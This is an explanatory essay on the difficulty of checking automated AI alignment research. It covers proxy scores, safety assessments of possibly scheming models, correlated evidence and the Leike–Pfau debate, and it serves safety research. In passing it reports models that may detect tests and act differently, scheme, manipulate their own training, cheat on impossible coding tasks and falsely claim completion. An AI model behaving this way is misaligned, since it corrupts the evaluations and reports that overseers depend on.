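All these scores are proxy measures, so agents may improve them without making progress on the problem that worries alignment researchers most, which is supervising AI systems whose work people can't judge. PGR was designed with that problem in mind, but calculating it requires correct labels. Researchers can use it only on tasks where somebody already knows the answers, and have to hope that the methods also work on tasks where nobody does.

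Leike accepts much of this. People can still read and understand what today's models produce, and Leike expects many current methods to work less well once they can't. Improving a model would then be like raising its score on a test that researchers can't see and don't fully trust. Leike also reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its research on supervising advanced AI focused on them for much of 2025. The team doesn't know why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has labels don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so methods that rely on it don't help.

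Benchmarks also can't reveal progress on a failure nobody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that a failure may have no test because it is new or too minor in today's models, yet may become dangerous in more capable ones. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues, as Leike does, that models have become more aligned by several measures, but concludes that the improvement is too small for the higher stakes that come with greater capabilities.

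Leike argues that people need only build an AI system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a vastly superhuman system themselves. They would still be able to read its work. But Leike classes automated alignment research as a hard fuzzy task too, so the available scores cover only part of what such a system would have to do. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually be used to train AI systems to evaluate fuzzier work, such as planning a research project. To test whether this had succeeded, researchers would need to compare the systems' evaluations with trustworthy judgements of research plans, but experts often disagree about how good a plan is.

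## Alignment research tasks that are costly or unsafe to check

Before a company releases a new AI model, somebody has to judge how dangerous it might be. Bowkis and colleagues, whose work on this comes mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that automated research could lead to a badly wrong judgement even if no AI system tries to sabotage the research.

In one plan, each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. Agent 1 and a team of people study Agent 2 and combine their results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely Agent 2 is to be scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys Agent 2, which then helps to assess Agent 3. The agents do a larger share of the research with each round.

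Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a case in which the research looks convincing but the estimate is wrong. Researchers who failed to find a way to align the next agent would at least know it, but they might not notice a wrong estimate. Other sciences often recover from such errors. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory forced them to give up the idea. A company that mistakenly deploys a scheming model may not get the chance to correct the mistake.

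Two parts of the assessment are especially hard to supervise: judging a model's real alignment from test results, and combining results that depend on the same assumptions.

### What a passed test says about alignment

Nobody can directly measure how an advanced model would behave if it had the power to do serious harm. Researchers use proxy measures instead, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the network, and experiments on weaker models. They then have to decide how much they can infer from these results about the model they care about.

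A passed test is evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would have been more likely to fail it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the attack fails, the probability that the model is unsafe drops from 50% to 10%. But if the attack also works on 85% of safe models, a failed attack lowers that probability only to 40%.

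Rare behaviour is harder to rule out. If an unsafe model does something harmful on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one does so on one in 2,000, seeing no harm on 520 prompts lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 44%. More prompts would help, but researchers also need to know how an unsafe model would behave in the test. They can learn this for familiar faults by training models to have them, but they can only guess how a model more capable than any before it would behave, since it may recognise that it is being tested.

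A review of a published safety case gives some idea of how long such judgements take. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, because this would require both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled people, and the model had done poorly on tests of these abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that six people each spent about a day a week on the argument for three months, or four person-months in total.

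The reviewers concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. They also found the stealth tests less independent than one might expect from their number. They decided against reporting numerical estimates, partly because the probabilities would have been highly subjective.

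They also disputed DeepMind's reasoning about stealth. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million without any concealment.

The reviewers spent some of the four months reconstructing information that DeepMind hadn't published, so reviewers inside the company could probably work faster. But this was only one round of review of a single argument about one model.

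### Ten studies that share an assumption

Suppose again that a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Agents run ten studies of it. A safe model would pass every study, while an unsafe one would have a 50% chance of passing each one. The model passes all ten.

If the studies are independent, an unsafe model has one chance in 1,024 of doing this. The probability that the model is unsafe is therefore

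(1/1,024) / (1 + 1/1,024) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that all ten studies assume the model can't tell a test from real use. There is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, in which case even an unsafe model would pass every study. The chance that an unsafe model passes all ten is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/1,024) ≈ 0.101

and the probability that the model is unsafe is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. That is more than 90 times the first estimate, although the studies and their results are the same.

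| Studies passed | Risk if the studies are independent | Risk with a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | almost zero | 9.1% |

Someone who checked the studies one at a time could easily miss the problem, because it barely changes what a single study shows. Running more studies of the same kind doesn't help much. One extra study that didn't depend on the assumption would lower the risk from 9.2% to 4.8%, even if an unsafe model had a 50% chance of passing it. Testing the assumption itself could help more. If that reduced the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the risk would fall to 1.1%. A reviewer with little time should therefore find out what the studies have in common before reading any of them closely.

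The 10% is invented, and the resulting risk depends almost entirely on it. A 2% chance that the assumption is false would give a risk of about 2%, and a 20% chance would give 17%. In a real assessment, researchers would have to estimate this figure by judgement, and they can't do that for an assumption they haven't noticed.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how AI assistants come to behave as they do. They add that papers can depend on one another as a group even when no two appear related, and that connections can appear suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that relies on models being unable to do this fails at once. An agent could pick out a few key papers to make the connections easier to follow, but people would then have to trust its selection.

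Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's authors, sees some reason to expect that current safety techniques, too, could all fail at the same time and for the same basic reasons, according to a summary of his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*.

A reader of Bowkis and colleagues pointed out a precedent in finance. Before 2008, analysts priced bundles of loans using correlations from a period when house prices had only risen. Their calculations were reasonable given those data, but the total risk turned out to be far higher once prices fell. The data included no fall in house prices, so better arithmetic would not have helped.

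Another reader thought the paper exaggerates the danger of overconfidence. People who know that AI-written research contains hidden errors will trust it less, so they might change their minds only as much after millions of AI-written papers as they would after thousands of human-written ones. On this view, the main harm is lost productivity. The example above fits this view: the ten studies that share an assumption provide about as much evidence as three independent ones. A researcher who allows for this correctly won't be overconfident, but will have gained little from the other seven. It is hard to know how much to discount such studies, though, and a company in a hurry to release a model may be tempted to discount them too little.

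### Why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones

Human researchers also share assumptions and make mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues think that AI errors will be harder to find, partly because of how developers train AI systems. If people grade an agent's work, training removes only the errors they notice. Human researchers also want to please their reviewers, but training optimises agents for approval much more strongly.

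Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. This is easy to fix once noticed, but reviewers used to human work might not check the file names. Models can also pick up subtler clues, such as signs of who wrote a text.

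AI agents with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, and so do AI checkers. These shared mistakes become harder to trace as the agents produce more research. Ten studies contain 45 pairs that might share an assumption, while 1,000 studies contain 499,500. Reviewers under pressure to keep up may also check each study less carefully. Eventually, the best arguments about superhuman systems may use concepts that people can't follow.

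Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. The developers could count these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. The figures are therefore weak evidence of whether people would miss errors in alignment research, and the paper doesn't directly compare how often reviewers catch AI errors and human ones.

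AI-run research also has an advantage that the paper doesn't weigh against these problems. A reviewer can give an agent the same project again with one assumption changed and see whether it reaches the same conclusion, whereas a person can't repeat a project as if for the first time.

### When the most direct test is too dangerous

The surest way to find out how a model behaves in the real world is to deploy it and watch. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, points out that for a sufficiently powerful model, this test could cause the catastrophe that researchers want to prevent.

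Griffin compares the problem to testing a drug. A petri dish experiment is safe but may not show what the drug does in a patient. Giving the drug to a patient is much more informative but may kill the patient if the drug is dangerous. Researchers have to trade off how direct a test is against how safe it is.

For research on AI capabilities, the trade-off is usually manageable. A company that wants an AI system to make money can test it first with a pretend trading account, then with a real one, and finally by having it try to raise a whole company's value by any legal means. Each test is more realistic than the last and failing it costs more, but a company can survive several failures and learn from each. Even work that is hard to judge, such as a document about company culture, may eventually affect something measurable, such as profit. Likewise, a good idea for improving a model should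 eventually raise its scores. Griffin claims only that this feedback is fairly safe; the more capable model that results may still be dangerous.

Alignment research has some intermediate tests too. Companies release today's models to the public and learn from faults that do limited harm. How well these lessons apply to a later model depends on how similar the two models are, which Griffin names as one of the main uncertainties. Another is whether progress on measurable goals carries over to superhuman systems. A reader replied that AI progress has been fast but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases, which is encouraging. But even a small improvement could matter a great deal if it let a model hide its behaviour from its testers.

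Safe tests can also become too slow. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment could try hundreds of methods because training took only about half an hour each time. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. To be 95% confident that such a failure occurs in fewer than 2% of two-day runs, researchers would need about 150 runs without one, or 300 days of running time for a single method. They could run many at once, but somebody would still have to check that none of the runs contained a failure. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

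Griffin notes that what matters is whether researchers have solved alignment for a given level of capability by the time AI systems reach it. Slower progress is therefore not necessarily a disaster.

### Conceptual research

For some alignment questions, no useful test exists when people need the answer. An AI might write a 30-page argument that a superhuman AI made of many narrow parts couldn't develop goals of its own. Nobody has built a superhuman AI of this kind, and researchers don't agree on a formal definition of a goal. Reviewers can look for gaps in the argument, but they may disagree about whether a gap is serious, and no experiment can settle the disagreement.

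Carlsmith compares such conceptual research to philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates, where disagreements tend to last. Academic philosophers do often agree on which work is good, even when they disagree about the answers. That agreement might be enough to train an AI system to do philosophy as well as the best human philosophers, but it isn't enough for deciding whether to rely on a particular conclusion.

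The time saved may also be small. If a researcher needs 40 hours to develop an argument and 30 hours to think through one written by AI, the speedup can't exceed about 1.3×. Skimming the argument would take far less time, but without ground truth the researcher couldn't measure what share of its errors they had caught.

Carlsmith gives some reasons to be more hopeful. Current AI systems are already fairly good at philosophy, and conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments. It might even be easier to automate than experimental science. Carlsmith has since written a separate essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, on the importance of getting AI systems to do this kind of thinking the way people do.

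How much conceptual research people need is also uncertain. Carlsmith expects that building a safe superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any person) will take a lot of it. Building an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts may take much less, just as people could build an AI physicist without first solving the open problems of physics. But they would still have to assess whether that system was safe, which is partly conceptual work because it involves weighing different kinds of evidence.

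Dividing the work among specialists, with a mathematician checking the proofs and an engineer checking the code, only partly solves the problem, because somebody still has to understand how the parts fit together. A reader who replied to Griffin observed that governments and company heads might have to take that person's word for it. Army officers were in a similar position during the Second World War, when physicists told them that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

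### Pfau and Leike on judgement calls

Even ordinary experimental work depends on judgement. Jacob Pfau, another of Bowkis's co-authors, objected in a reply to *Alignment is not solved* that Leike's ways of compensating for AI systems' weak research taste assume people can find and check the judgement calls. Agents make such calls throughout a project, and nobody has time to check them all.

Pfau also argued that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If a few closely related models do most of the research, much of this self-correction disappears.

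Leike agrees that shared errors are a concern, but expects people to keep reviewing the important results for some time while agents take over more of the work. If reviewers notice agents repeating a mistake, they can change the instructions. Leike also thinks most of the judgement calls don't matter much.

That helps only if people can tell which judgement calls matter. In a project with 200 judgement calls, four of which could change the conclusion, checking those four at five minutes each would take 20 minutes, while checking all 200 would take almost 17 hours. An agent could help find the four by repeating the analysis with one choice changed each time, but it could test only the choices it had recorded.

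Reviewing only the results that seem important can also fail, because a study that wrongly finds no sign of scheming may look routine and go unchecked. That mistake is more dangerous than reporting a false one, since a surprising sign of scheming is bound to attract attention.

Pfau also worried that as models move beyond human ability, there will be less human work to anchor their judgement. Leike answered that an automated researcher doesn't need to go far beyond human ability, and that companies can collect training data from alignment researchers. Pfau responded that agents may develop good judgement that people can't follow. Experienced scientists often have a sense of which ideas are promising that they can't fully explain, and an agent that produces many papers' worth of research in a week could develop something similar. People would then have to let the agent steer the research by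 this judgement or give up much of the speed.

Leike and Pfau agree on more than their exchange might suggest. Leike accepts that getting better work from AI systems on fuzzy tasks is one of the weakest parts of the plan. His case is strongest while people can still read and judge the important work, and Pfau's main worry is that there will be too much of it, and it will be too strange, for people to keep doing so.

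### Ways to make these tasks easier to check

Companies have good commercial reasons to solve some of these problems. As Carlsmith points out, they also need to judge AI-written business strategies and ideas for treating cancer. But he cautions that they may automate AI capabilities research first, because its results are easier to measure, and solve the harder evaluation problems too late. He adds that mistakes in a safety assessment may do much more damage than mistakes in a business plan.

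People can also learn about a piece of work by studying its source. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes a detailed alibi partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented it. The same alibi would be weaker evidence if it came from a superintelligence. With AI systems, researchers can study how behaviour carries over from tasks they can judge to harder ones. Suppose they can mark physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, then use the result to estimate how it will do on level 3. The estimate could be badly wrong if level 3 requires something new, or if the model is deliberately misleading them.

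This approach has another problem when the task is to measure alignment. Bowkis and colleagues consider an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may learn the wrong thing, and nobody can check its new tests against the truth.

Another approach is to break a hard judgement into easier ones. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, the judge may have to settle only the one point that decides their disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues think this can help, but some of the smaller questions will still be difficult, such as how far the results of an experiment on a weaker model apply to a stronger one. Existing methods also provide no good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are connected.

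Researchers can test methods on hard questions whose answers they already know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts judge work that experts can check, or giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. Carlsmith suggests asking physicists who don't know string theory to reproduce recent results in that field with AI help. For conceptual work, researchers could plant flaws in philosophical arguments and run trials like the one Leike describes. Success would be encouraging, but it wouldn't guarantee that a method works on questions nobody can answer yet.

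Bowkis and colleagues also propose a direct test of how well people can check a whole body of research. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another would try to find them with AI assistance. The test would measure what fraction of the hidden errors the second team finds and identify the kinds it misses.

For combining evidence, they point to Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that some engineers use in safety cases to show how the probability of one claim depends on others. In the ten-study example, the diagram would connect the shared assumption to all ten studies, and the calculation would give 9% instead of 0.1%. But somebody has to think of the assumption before putting it in the diagram.

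A more ambitious proposal is to have one agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the new studies would be scored on how well it did. People would have much less to read and fewer connections to trace. However, this score rewards preserving the original conclusions, so a mistaken assumption behind all the original work could easily carry over into the new studies.

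Part of the problem may be more manageable than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. One reader of their paper, who works on testing physical AI systems, pointed out that engineers can measure which relevant situations their tests have covered and search systematically for kinds they have overlooked. This replaces one vague judgement with many specific checks. These checks don't show whether the tests measure alignment, and they work less well if a model behaves differently because it is being tested.

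Better software might also save reviewers time. Another participant in that discussion has been building a display that shows each study's hypothesis, lets people rerun the study with one click, and marks studies that use the same data, so that a fault in the data counts against all of them. The developer hasn't yet found a version useful enough to replace an ordinary agent workflow.
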